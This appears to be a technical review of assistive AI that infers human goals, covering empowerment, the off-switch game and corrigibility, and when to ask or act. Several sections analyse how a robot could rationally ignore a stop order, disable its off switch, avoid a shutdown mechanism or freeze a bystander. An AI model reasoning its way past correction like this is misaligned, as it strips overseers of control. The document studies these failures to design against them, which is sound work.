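The helper uses a particle filter with 20 guesses at the goal, each with a predicted plan. It then looks for a useful next step, which can be part of the final goal or something the person would do on the way. With the weights on saved time and effort set to 1, as in the tests, the value of a step is

$$V = p\,\max(N_P - N_A,\, 0) - N_A - w\,\Delta$$

$p$ is the share of guesses that include the step, and $N_P$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of moves the person and the helper would each need to complete it. $\Delta$ is how much further the step would take the home from its original state, and $w$ is the weight given to $\Delta$.

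Suppose someone has picked up two forks and may be setting either the kitchen table or the coffee table. The helper could put plates on the kitchen table in 10 moves, a job that would take the person 32. If the two tables are equally likely, this is worth $0.5 \times 22 - 10 = 1$, leaving aside the last term. The helper could instead hand the plates to the person in 8 moves, saving them a trip of 25. The person needs plates either way, so this is worth $17 - 8 = 9$. Once the person walks to the kitchen table and $p$ rises to 1, putting the plates there is worth $22 - 10 = 12$ and becomes the better choice.

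The last term in the formula also makes the helper tidy up. If it has fetched a fork that turns out to be unnecessary, returning the fork brings the home closer to its original state. Without this term, the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes and was slightly less useful. But the formula doesn't count the moves the person would need to correct a misplaced object. This omission matters little for plates, but it would make the formula unsafe for actions with a large $L$.

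Puig and colleagues ran 100 test episodes in two unfamiliar apartments. A helper that knew the goal achieved a speedup of 129%, meaning the pair needed less than half as many steps as the person needed alone. NOPA outperformed every other method that had to infer the goal. Its lead over a helper that pursued only the most likely goal grew when both were trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000, which made their guesses less accurate. In an earlier version of the challenge, helpers that acted on uncertain guesses undid goals the person had already achieved.

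Ten people also did tasks in the simulation, and the three helpers they worked with ranked in the same order. In MindZero's household tests, Zhang and colleagues used the same challenge and method of choosing steps, so the speedups depend partly on this cautious planning.

Reversible actions help by reducing $L$. Suppose the assistant at the building table sets its block down loosely instead of gluing it. The person has to glue it later, which lowers the gain from 10 to 8. If correcting a misplaced loose block means a loss of 6, the expected value at a belief of 0.76 is 4.6, compared with −16 for the glued block. But undoing an action still takes time, and an assistant that reverses course at every new guess may achieve nothing, as happened with the large models in MindZero's grid world.

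### Small authority and easy override

We can limit an assistant's authority by letting it do less or by letting the person stop it early. If the assistant does only a tenth as much, both $G$ and $L$ shrink to a tenth. The expected value of a harmful action then rises from −16 to −1.6, which is less harmful but still not worthwhile. If the person can stop the assistant early, only $L$ shrinks. Stopping a wrong action after 5% of the damage reduces $L$ from 100 to 5, which raises the expected value from −16 to 6.4.

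Fu and colleagues' robot arm combines the two, because its share of the movement is small and the person can steer against it. A deletion command does all its damage at once, so the person has to override it before it runs. For the same reason, the alert from Fowler's credit card company came too late to prevent the purchase.

Overriding an agent also depends on someone watching it. Tang and colleagues compared agents that work inside a code editor with agents that run from a command line, which developers tend to give larger tasks. Among episodes that caused damage, the damage reached beyond the code to the wider project in 31% of command-line cases and 13% of editor cases, and reached outside systems in 8% and 2%, respectively. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the figures don't prove that closer supervision caused the difference. Tang and colleagues warn that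 developers are unlikely to keep up with constant review as agents work alone for longer.

### Widening the person's options

Du and colleagues propose an assistant that doesn't infer a goal at all and instead tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec a)} I(\vec a;\, s_T \mid s)$$

Here $\vec a$ is a sequence of the person's actions from situation $s$, and $s_T$ is the situation at the end of it. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much an observer would learn about the outcome from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. For example, someone with two places to put the next block has an empowerment of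 1 bit. If the assistant clears clutter so that there are four places, empowerment rises to 2 bits, whatever the person is building.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in the grid with heavy blocks. The next table shows the results when the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. A trial counted as failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps leaves out failed trials.

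| Assistant | Goal reached | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two goals, true goal included | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two goals, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when it had a short, correct list of possible goals. It failed about half the time when the list was either wrong or complete but long. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list. When the person started in a corner, the differences were much smaller, and goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since an assistant that had blocked the goal by mistake could switch to empowerment and move the block away.

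They also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, each sharing control of the spacecraft with an assistant that couldn't see the landing site. One version of the assistant earned rewards only for the game's results, while the other also earned a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the bonus was based on how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random continuations.

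People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The assistant had learned to slow and steady the craft, which left the steering to the player. But in trials with a larger bonus, the assistant mostly hovered and kept the player from landing at all. A craft on the ground has few options left, so an assistant that only maximises options would tend to prevent the landing.

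Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called *effective empowerment*. It measures how much the person's actions affect the future given how the person actually behaves, instead of the most they could achieve. A neural network estimates it by learning which later situations tend to follow each action, so the method can work from images. Myers and colleagues also prove a link to the person's reward:

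$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting slightly less, and $J$ is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have. The result assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, that they can eventually reach every situation, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over those situations. It also requires looking far ahead. Because $J$ is an average, the result is no guarantee for a person with one particular goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. This leaves the family fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent it.

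Their tests used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

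The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. But an assistant that moved at random did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third, so beating reward inference here is weak evidence that the new method would beat a good version of it. Du and colleagues' method also did worse than random moves in harder versions of their own grid. No real people took part in these tests.

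Puig and colleagues adapted the empowerment idea to their household challenge. At each step, the helper sampled 20 goals at random and took the step that the most goals shared. This gave little speedup, and they conclude that effective help in the home requires inferring the goal. Extra options do little for a person setting a table, but almost any new path helps someone trapped behind blocks. Widening options therefore seems most useful when the person is stuck or when a wrong guess would do serious harm.

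### More options for one person can mean fewer for another

If two people are building at the same table, an assistant that pushes all the loose blocks towards one of them gives that person more options and the other fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander, by the paper's definition, if the bystander has less effective empowerment than they would with an assistant that moves at random.

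They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objection applies at least as much to goal inference. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant with the two weaker assistants, but goal inference harmed the bystander far more often with the two more capable ones. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner. The user's goal was never in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.

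The assistant that could freeze the bystander often did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring version treated these movements as interference. The empowerment version had less reason to freeze anyone, because it assumed the bystander would keep moving when it calculated the user's options.

These percentages measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much they lost. The simulated bystanders also never changed their behaviour in response, whereas real people might complain or work somewhere else.

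Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, the new version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues note that the method doesn't determine whose options should count for more.

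## Whether the assistant should follow a correction it disagrees with

An override protects the person only if the assistant responds to it. Suppose the assistant is about to place a block and the person says "stop". The word is an order, but it is also evidence about the person's goal. An assistant that treats it only as evidence may decide to carry on.

Let the block be worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and suppose the person says the wrong thing one time in ten. If the assistant's belief that the block is right starts at 0.6, "stop" lowers it to

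$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.14$$

and the assistant should stop. If the belief starts at 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.68. Placing the block still has an expected value of 3.6, so an assistant that simply maximises expected reward will place it. A second "stop" would lower the belief to 0.19 if the assistant treats the two orders as independent, but it would change nothing if the assistant puts both down to the same misunderstanding.

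### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can also prevent the correction. The robot has a plan. The person knows what the plan is worth to them, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. The pair then gets whatever the plan is worth.
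- It can announce the plan and wait. The person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of $6 - 4 = 2$. A perfectly informed person who never errs would allow the plan if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

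Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot gains from waiting because the person's decision depends on whether the plan is good, not because it is rewarded for keeping the switch. If lightning hit the switch 40% of the time regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth only $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$.

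Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

which falls below the value of acting once $e$ exceeds 0.4. If the robot's belief in the plan is 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so waiting stops paying above $e = 0.05$.

| Belief that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time | Wait, person errs 30% of the time |
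|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.996 | 9.92 | 9.96 | 8.96 | 6.96 |

When gains and losses are equal, waiting is better only if the person errs less often than the assistant expects its own plan to be wrong. The last row uses the probability that the flawed human model assigned to a wall after the person had laid eight blocks of a tower's base. An assistant with that belief would accept a veto only from someone who errs less than 0.4% of the time, even though the belief is badly wrong and needs correcting.

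Larger losses make waiting more attractive. With a gain of $G$, a loss of $L$ and a belief of $p$, waiting beats acting when

$$p\,e\,G < (1-p)(1-e)L$$

If the assistant glues its blocks in place and the penalty for a wrong block is 100, it should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, even when it is 95% sure it is right.

The value of waiting for the person's approval also depends on which kind of error the person makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to any belief and lets the person's error rate differ between good and bad plans. At a belief of 0.6, waiting is worth 4.2 if a nervous person vetoes 30% of the good plans and all of the bad ones. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting without asking.

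A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to defer, but it would also make the robot worse at choosing plans, and in simulations this loss grew with the number of plans available. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

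The theorem also covers only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 point and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot infers that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left and might earn up to 99 points by proposing the other, so it stays on. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves the problem in this example, because a person who wants a different proposal can say "wait", so "switch off" implies that nothing else is worth trying.

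### When inferring beats obeying

An assistant that always obeys repeats all of the person's mistakes. Suppose the next block belongs beside the last one with probability 0.8 and on top of it otherwise. The person knows which is right but asks for the wrong place 30% of the time, so an obedient assistant is right 70% of the time. An assistant that combines the request with the prior probabilities is right 80% of the time. It puts the block beside the last one even when the person says "on top", because that request raises the probability of "on top" only from 0.2 to 0.37.

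This advantage depends on an accurate estimate of how often the person errs. If the person errs only 5% of the time, the obedient assistant is right 95% of the time, while an assistant that still assumes a 30% error rate remains right 80% of the time.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that, if its model is correct, an assistant that makes the best use of a person's orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The first assistant obeys every order only if the person never errs.

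They then ran simulations in which a person ordered one of ten actions in each round. Each action had ten numerical features, and its reward was a weighted sum of them. Only the person knew the weights. Orders followed the Boltzmann rule with beta at 0.5 (2 in the paper, where a higher beta means more noise). The robot estimated the weights by *maximum likelihood*, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable, without a prior.

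Over time, the robot earned more reward than one that always obeyed. It obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. With a more erratic person, the robot eventually gained more but took longer to do so.

The results changed when the robot's list of features was wrong. With some features missing, it disobeyed too often and could earn less than an obedient robot. With extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than with the correct list and still reached the full advantage.

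The building task shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose the assistant scores a block only by its height, multiplied by some weight. The highest place is best if the weight is positive and the lowest if it is negative, so no weight favours the middle. If the person wants a block in the middle to support a shelf, the assistant will treat the order as a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

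Based on their simulations, Milli and colleagues recommend listing too many features rather than too few. However, the longer lists in those simulations always included every feature the person cared about. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive set of goals can hide mistakes, and this warning still applies when the larger set leaves out the true goal.

A wrong assumption about the person's rationality did not change the maximum likelihood robot's choices, because it multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. It can change the choice of a robot that also uses a prior, as in the example with 5% and 30% errors. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to consider methods that are not optimal in theory but depend less on an accurate model.

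### Testing the model before trusting it

Maximum likelihood also gives the robot a way to detect missing features. If it has seen only one order, it follows that order whenever some set of weights would make it the best choice. A robot with the right features should therefore be able to explain almost any single order. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it infers.
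2. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
3. If it would have done so nearly every time, it starts to act on its own inferences. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

In the simulations, this robot did better than the untested one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

The test can miss errors elsewhere in the model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Suppose the assistant records both setting a block down loosely and gluing it down as "place". The person orders ten blocks set down loosely, and the assistant passes the test by explaining all ten orders correctly, but then it glues every block down. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could pass the test and then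 ignore shutdown orders permanently.

### Errors that remove the reason to stop

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the plan are sound. Carey examines what happens when the robot has the wrong reward function. In the example, a hidden number $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows it. A risky action has a reward of $2 - 52\theta$, and a safe one has a reward of 1. In 90% of cases the robot has the right formula, but in 10% a programming error flips the sign, and the robot believes the risky action's reward is $2 + 52\theta$.

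A faulty robot always takes the risky action, and the person loses 50 if $\theta$ is 1. The fault and $\theta = 1$ occur together in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Carey then tries several remedies.

| Remedy | What the faulty robot does when told to stop | Average result for the person |
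|---|---|---|
| An off switch that the robot may decide to obey | Ignores it | Negative |
| A hard-coded response to the off switch | Stops | 0.9 with a simple strategy |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the situation where the switch works | Avoids it | Negative |
| A large reward for stopping | Stops, but a working robot also switches itself off | 0 |
| A reward for stopping equal to what the robot expects from continuing | Stops if avoiding the switch costs a little, avoids it if that brings a small gain | Positive or negative |

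The first remedy fails because an order can only give the robot information about $\theta$. With the wrong sign, continuing looks better than stopping whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so nothing the person says about $\theta$ can make stopping look right. The large reward fails because it does not solve the shutdown problem as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines it. An agent should neither block the switch nor force its use, and should work effectively the rest of the time.

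Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problems. In the off-switch game, a robot whose prior rules out the possibility that its plan is harmful is certain (belief 1) that the plan is good. Acting is then worth 10 and waiting is worth $10 - 10e$, so the robot bypasses anyone who might make even a rare mistake.

### Whether broader uncertainty is enough

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that a robot can also refuse to be switched off, keep learning what people want, and then act on what it has learned. In the building task, the assistant might expect to identify the structure after a few more moves and earn 10 by finishing it, while being switched off earns nothing. If the person wants an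 arch but the assistant's goal set doesn't include one, the assistant would resist the switch, watch for longer and then build a tower.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap, since the robot's only source of information in their game is the person's decision about the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well calibrated the agent is and what other sources of information it has.

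Russell replies that a robot should start with a weak prior over many possible goals. While it can still learn, it will act cautiously and ask permission. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal zero probability. Continuing to observe might also do harm, for instance if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot has reason to let the person veto that too. If the prior leaves out the true goal but includes one that is 99.9% as good, people would probably still be much better off than without the robot.

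Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops deferring when it expects that nothing more is worth what it would take to learn, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. If the rule it learns by is flawed, it may settle on a goal that people would hate, and it won't let them correct the rule.

A broad prior over goals isn't enough, because a flawed human model can still nearly rule out the true goal, as it did with the wide-based tower. The assistant also has to be uncertain about how people pursue their goals, and commenters on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggest including many human models for this reason. If the assistant had given a 10% chance to a model in which tower builders lay a base first, its belief in a wall after eight blocks would be 0.94 instead of 0.996. It would then accept a veto from someone who errs up to 6% of the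 time, instead of 0.4%. This improvement depends on the designer having thought to include the right model.

Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the rest of the system has failed, so the switch shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being free of serious errors. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override everything else. The rest of the system must have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, and some incentive to keep it. He considers such a design feasible within assistance games but doesn't provide one.

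In the off-switch example, suppose the robot is 95% confident that its plan is good and the person errs 10% of the time. If that confidence is accurate, acting is worth 9 and always deferring to the person is worth 8.5, so deferring loses 0.5. If such plans are actually good only 60% of the time, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5, so deferring gains 3. Always deferring is therefore better on average if more than one in seven of these beliefs are inflated by this much.

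### Ranking deference above the task

Some proposals write deference into the robot's goal instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a given goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the person's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
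2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing what anyone could still achieve afterwards.
5. **Task reward:** the ordinary value of the work, between $-B$ and $B$.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in decreasing order. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that lower scores can't outweigh higher ones. For deference, the condition is

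$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$$

For example, suppose $B$ is 10, the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference part of the sum by 146. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together lower the sum by at most $84 + 41 + 20 = 145$, so the assistant waits, whether its belief in the plan is 0.6 or 0.9999 and however often it thinks the person errs.

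Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an assistant with such weights always waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. The proof holds even when the person and the assistant have different information. That matters because, as Nayebi reports, Garber and colleagues (2025) found that giving the person more information can make an ordinary reward-maximising assistant less willing to wait.

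Waiting helps only if the person uses the veto well. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1, but the person approves everything, so the result is −2 even though the assistant does all that the ranking requires. To guarantee that the person is no worse off on average, Nayebi assumes that the person stops the assistant whenever stopping looks better given what they know, and that stopping is safe to begin with. The second assumption could fail for a robot holding up half an arch.

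The assistant must also measure the five scores accurately. If its estimate of the total is never off by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, and its plan falls short of the best one by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

where $C$ is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, $C$ is about 3, so keeping this probability below 3% requires a combined error of about 0.01 on a total that can exceed 100. The limit on $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ applies to every possible situation, including ones unlike anything in training.

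For language models, Nayebi suggests basing the deference score on the probability the model gives to a stop signal. Learning to recognise a stop order is a much narrower task than learning everything a person wants, so this proposal partly answers Carey's objection. But a learned score is harder to verify than a small shutdown module.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to any new agents the assistant creates, which must inherit the same five scores. This version needs larger gaps between the weights, because otherwise the assistant might skip approval now to gain a reward in later rounds. If the discount factor is one half or more, raising the weight on deference can't create a large enough gap, so the designer must also limit the rewards.

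The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker rewrites the scores. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever break these rules. Such a program could also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. It is possible to check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, but this can't rule out a later violation.

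## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask

An assistant that doubts its guess can ask the person what they want, or wait and see what they do next, instead of acting on the guess. But a question interrupts the person, and waiting leaves them to do work that the assistant could have done.

### What an answer is worth

As before, acting at once on a belief of $p$ is worth $pG - (1-p)L$, where $G$ is the gain from a right guess and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. Now suppose the assistant can ask at a cost of $c$, and a truthful answer settles the goal. It will then build the right structure, whichever that is, and earn $G - c$. As long as acting beats doing nothing, asking improves on acting by

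$$G - c - \big[pG - (1-p)L\big] = (1-p)(G+L) - c$$

The term $(1-p)(G+L)$ is the *value of information*. With probability $p$ the answer confirms the guess and changes nothing. With probability $1-p$ it replaces a loss of $L$ with a gain of $G$. The assistant should ask as long as

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{G+L}$$

With $G$ at 10, $L$ at 6 and $c$ at 1, the threshold is 0.9375. After the person puts one block beside the first, the belief in a wall is 0.76, so asking beats acting by $0.24 \times 16 - 1 = 2.84$. After a second such block, the belief is 0.88 and the advantage of asking falls to 0.92. The assistant should ask in both cases, even though acting without asking has a positive expected value (6.2 and 8.1).

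If the assistant glues its blocks and $L$ is 100, the threshold rises to about 0.991. At both beliefs, gluing is worse than doing nothing, so the comparison is between asking and doing nothing, and asking is better by $G - c = 9$.

Real answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose only two structures are possible and the person misunderstands the question one time in ten. An assistant that follows the answer expects $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 6 = 8.4$ instead of 10, before subtracting the penalty for asking. If the assistant gives its best guess a probability of 0.76, asking still beats acting by about 1.2 after that penalty. At 0.88, the answer adds only 0.3, which is less than the penalty, so the assistant should act.

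### What waiting is worth

The assistant can get evidence from the person's next move without interrupting anyone. With beta at 1 and one block already beside the first, there is a 77% chance that the next block also goes alongside, which would raise the belief in a wall to 0.88. If it goes on top instead, the belief drops to 0.39. Suppose waiting for this move lowers the gain from 10 to 8, because the person places a block that the assistant could have placed.

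| Option | $L = 6$ | $L = 20$ | $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.2 | 2.9 | −16 |
| Wait for one move, then act only if it pays | 4.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Ask, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Waiting is better than acting when the penalty for a mistake is 20, because the assistant can see where the next block goes and hold back if it goes on top. Asking is better than either unless the penalty for interrupting is more than 6.5, as it might be while the person is balancing a block.

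When the penalty for a mistake is 6, watching one more move would be worthless even if waiting had no penalty, because nothing the person could do next would change the assistant's decision. Even if the next block goes on top, a wall is still the best guess, and acting on that guess still has a slightly positive expected value. But two blocks on top in a row would make a tower the best guess, and the chance of seeing them makes watching both moves worth 0.6 if waiting has no penalty. An assistant that looks only one move ahead would miss this.

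An assistant can also combine waiting and asking. Suppose waiting carries no penalty and asking a question carries a penalty of 3. Acting at once is worth 6.2, and asking at once is worth 7. Waiting for the person's next move, then asking only if the block goes on top, is worth 7.8.

### A shortcut that leaves questions out

Finding such combinations is a matter of planning in a POMDP. A standard reference is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The value of a belief $b$ is

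$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b_o)\Big]$$

Here $o$ is anything the assistant might observe next, such as a move or an answer, and $b_o$ is the belief it would then hold. A question adds nothing to the first term, but it adds to the second because the answer helps the assistant choose better later. But the number of possible future beliefs multiplies with every step, so few practical systems do the full calculation.

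The most common shortcut is *QMDP*, which goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The assistant solves an ordinary planning problem for each goal and averages the results:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s,a)$$

$Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone who knows the goal is $\theta$. The expected-cost rule in CLIPS has the same form.

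Averaging in this way assumes that the assistant will know the goal for certain after its next action. Under that assumption, asking a question is pointless, because waiting silently for the same time leads to the same future without interrupting the person. QMDP overrates waiting for the same reason. In the last column of the table, it would value waiting at 8, when the true value is 0. If the person is also waiting for the assistant, neither will act.

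The shortcut is also called *hindsight optimisation*, and *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) defends it for robot arms that a person steers. The person moves the joystick all the time, so the robot gets evidence without asking questions. The calculation is fast enough to respond to each movement, and a robot that kept asking would probably frustrate its user.

QMDP also allows the robot to help early. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) compared it with the usual approach, which gives no help until one goal is likely enough. In a feeding task with several bites of food on a plate, the usual approach took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31% of the time. The QMDP robot turned the fork the right way and moved towards all the bites at once. People reached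 their goals faster and with less joystick input when using QMDP, both in this task and in a simpler grasping task, but they preferred it only for feeding.

The method helps little when the robot's hand is directly between two objects, because no movement brings it closer to both. A quick question would help there, but QMDP never gives the robot a reason to ask one.

### Asking only when it matters

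In their 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues argue against having an assistant first learn what a person wants and only then act on it. Such an assistant must ask in advance about everything that might matter, whereas one that learns as it works can put off each question until the answer affects what it does next, and may never need to ask it.

Their example is a robot that is making an apple pie and may find worms in the apples. It doesn't know whether the person would want wormy apples in the compost or in the rubbish. If worms turn up in one pie out of five, asking in advance takes one question per pie, while asking only after finding worms takes one question per five pies on average. But waiting assumes that the person will still be there to answer.

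Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, make the point with a household robot that insists on learning how its owners want their walls painted before it will bake a cake. They suggest that questions should be relevant and timely, and that an assistant should work on what it can while keeping its options open. To measure what an action $a$ would close off, they use the average drop in what the assistant could still achieve under each possible reward, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

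$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(Q_\theta(s,\varnothing) - Q_\theta(s,a),\, 0)\big]$$

If the assistant could do nothing now and still earn $G$ later under every goal, this is $(1-p)(G+L)$, the same as the value of information. At a belief of 0.76, it is 3.84 for a loose block and 26.4 for a glued one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty to single actions rather than to whole plans. The assistant can therefore start a plan that will eventually close off options, and pause to learn more just before the step that does so. At the building table, it could fetch blocks and set them down loosely, then ask before opening the glue.

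*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies a related idea to training. Its method picks the questions most useful for finding a good way to act, instead of trying to learn the reward equally well everywhere.

### Three rules for when to ask

Practical systems usually replace the full calculation with a simpler test. Three recent versions use entropy, expected regret and calibrated sets of options.

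**Entropy.** The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues asks when the entropy of its belief, $H(b)$, is high enough compared with the cost of interrupting:

$$H(b) > C(t)\,\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of goals under consideration. The value of $C(t)$ jumps to a maximum after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking several questions in a row. Since $\log n$ is the largest entropy that $n$ goals can have, the robot is checking how close its uncertainty is to the maximum. In the building task, the entropy is 62% of the maximum after one block is placed beside the first and 37% after two. With $C$ at 0.5, the assistant would ask at 62% but not at 37%.

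In the simulated sessions without a list of recipes, the robot asked 1.94 questions on average, and asking raised the share of steps at which its best guess was right from 57.5% to 75.2%. A version with a full list of recipes and many recorded ways of cooking each one needed only 1.23 questions. With asking, its last wrong guess came 9% of the way through a session instead of 58%, and its few remaining mistakes disappeared. These results compare a robot that asks with one that doesn't, so they are stronger evidence for asking than for this threshold.

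Entropy doesn't measure whether the goal affects what the assistant should do. Suppose the belief is 0.49 for a wall, 0.49 for a staircase and 0.02 for a tower, and the assistant only has to place the next block. The entropy is 71% of the maximum, so with $C$ at 0.5 the assistant would ask. But a block beside the last one suits both a wall and a staircase. A question would prevent a mistake only 2% of the time, which makes it worth $0.02 \times 16 = 0.32$, less than the penalty of 1 for asking.

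A question can also be valuable when entropy is low. With a belief of 0.95 in a wall and 0.05 in a tower, the entropy is only 18% of the maximum for three goals, but if the block needs glue, the question is worth $0.05 \times 110 = 5.5$.

**Expected regret.** Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, propose that people ask when they stand to lose a lot by acting now instead of with full information. This expected regret equals the value of information, so it takes both uncertainty and cost into account. Their model turns it into a probability of asking:

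$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\tau\,(\text{regret} - k)\big)}$$

The number $k$ acts as a soft threshold, and $\tau$ sets how sharply behaviour changes around it.

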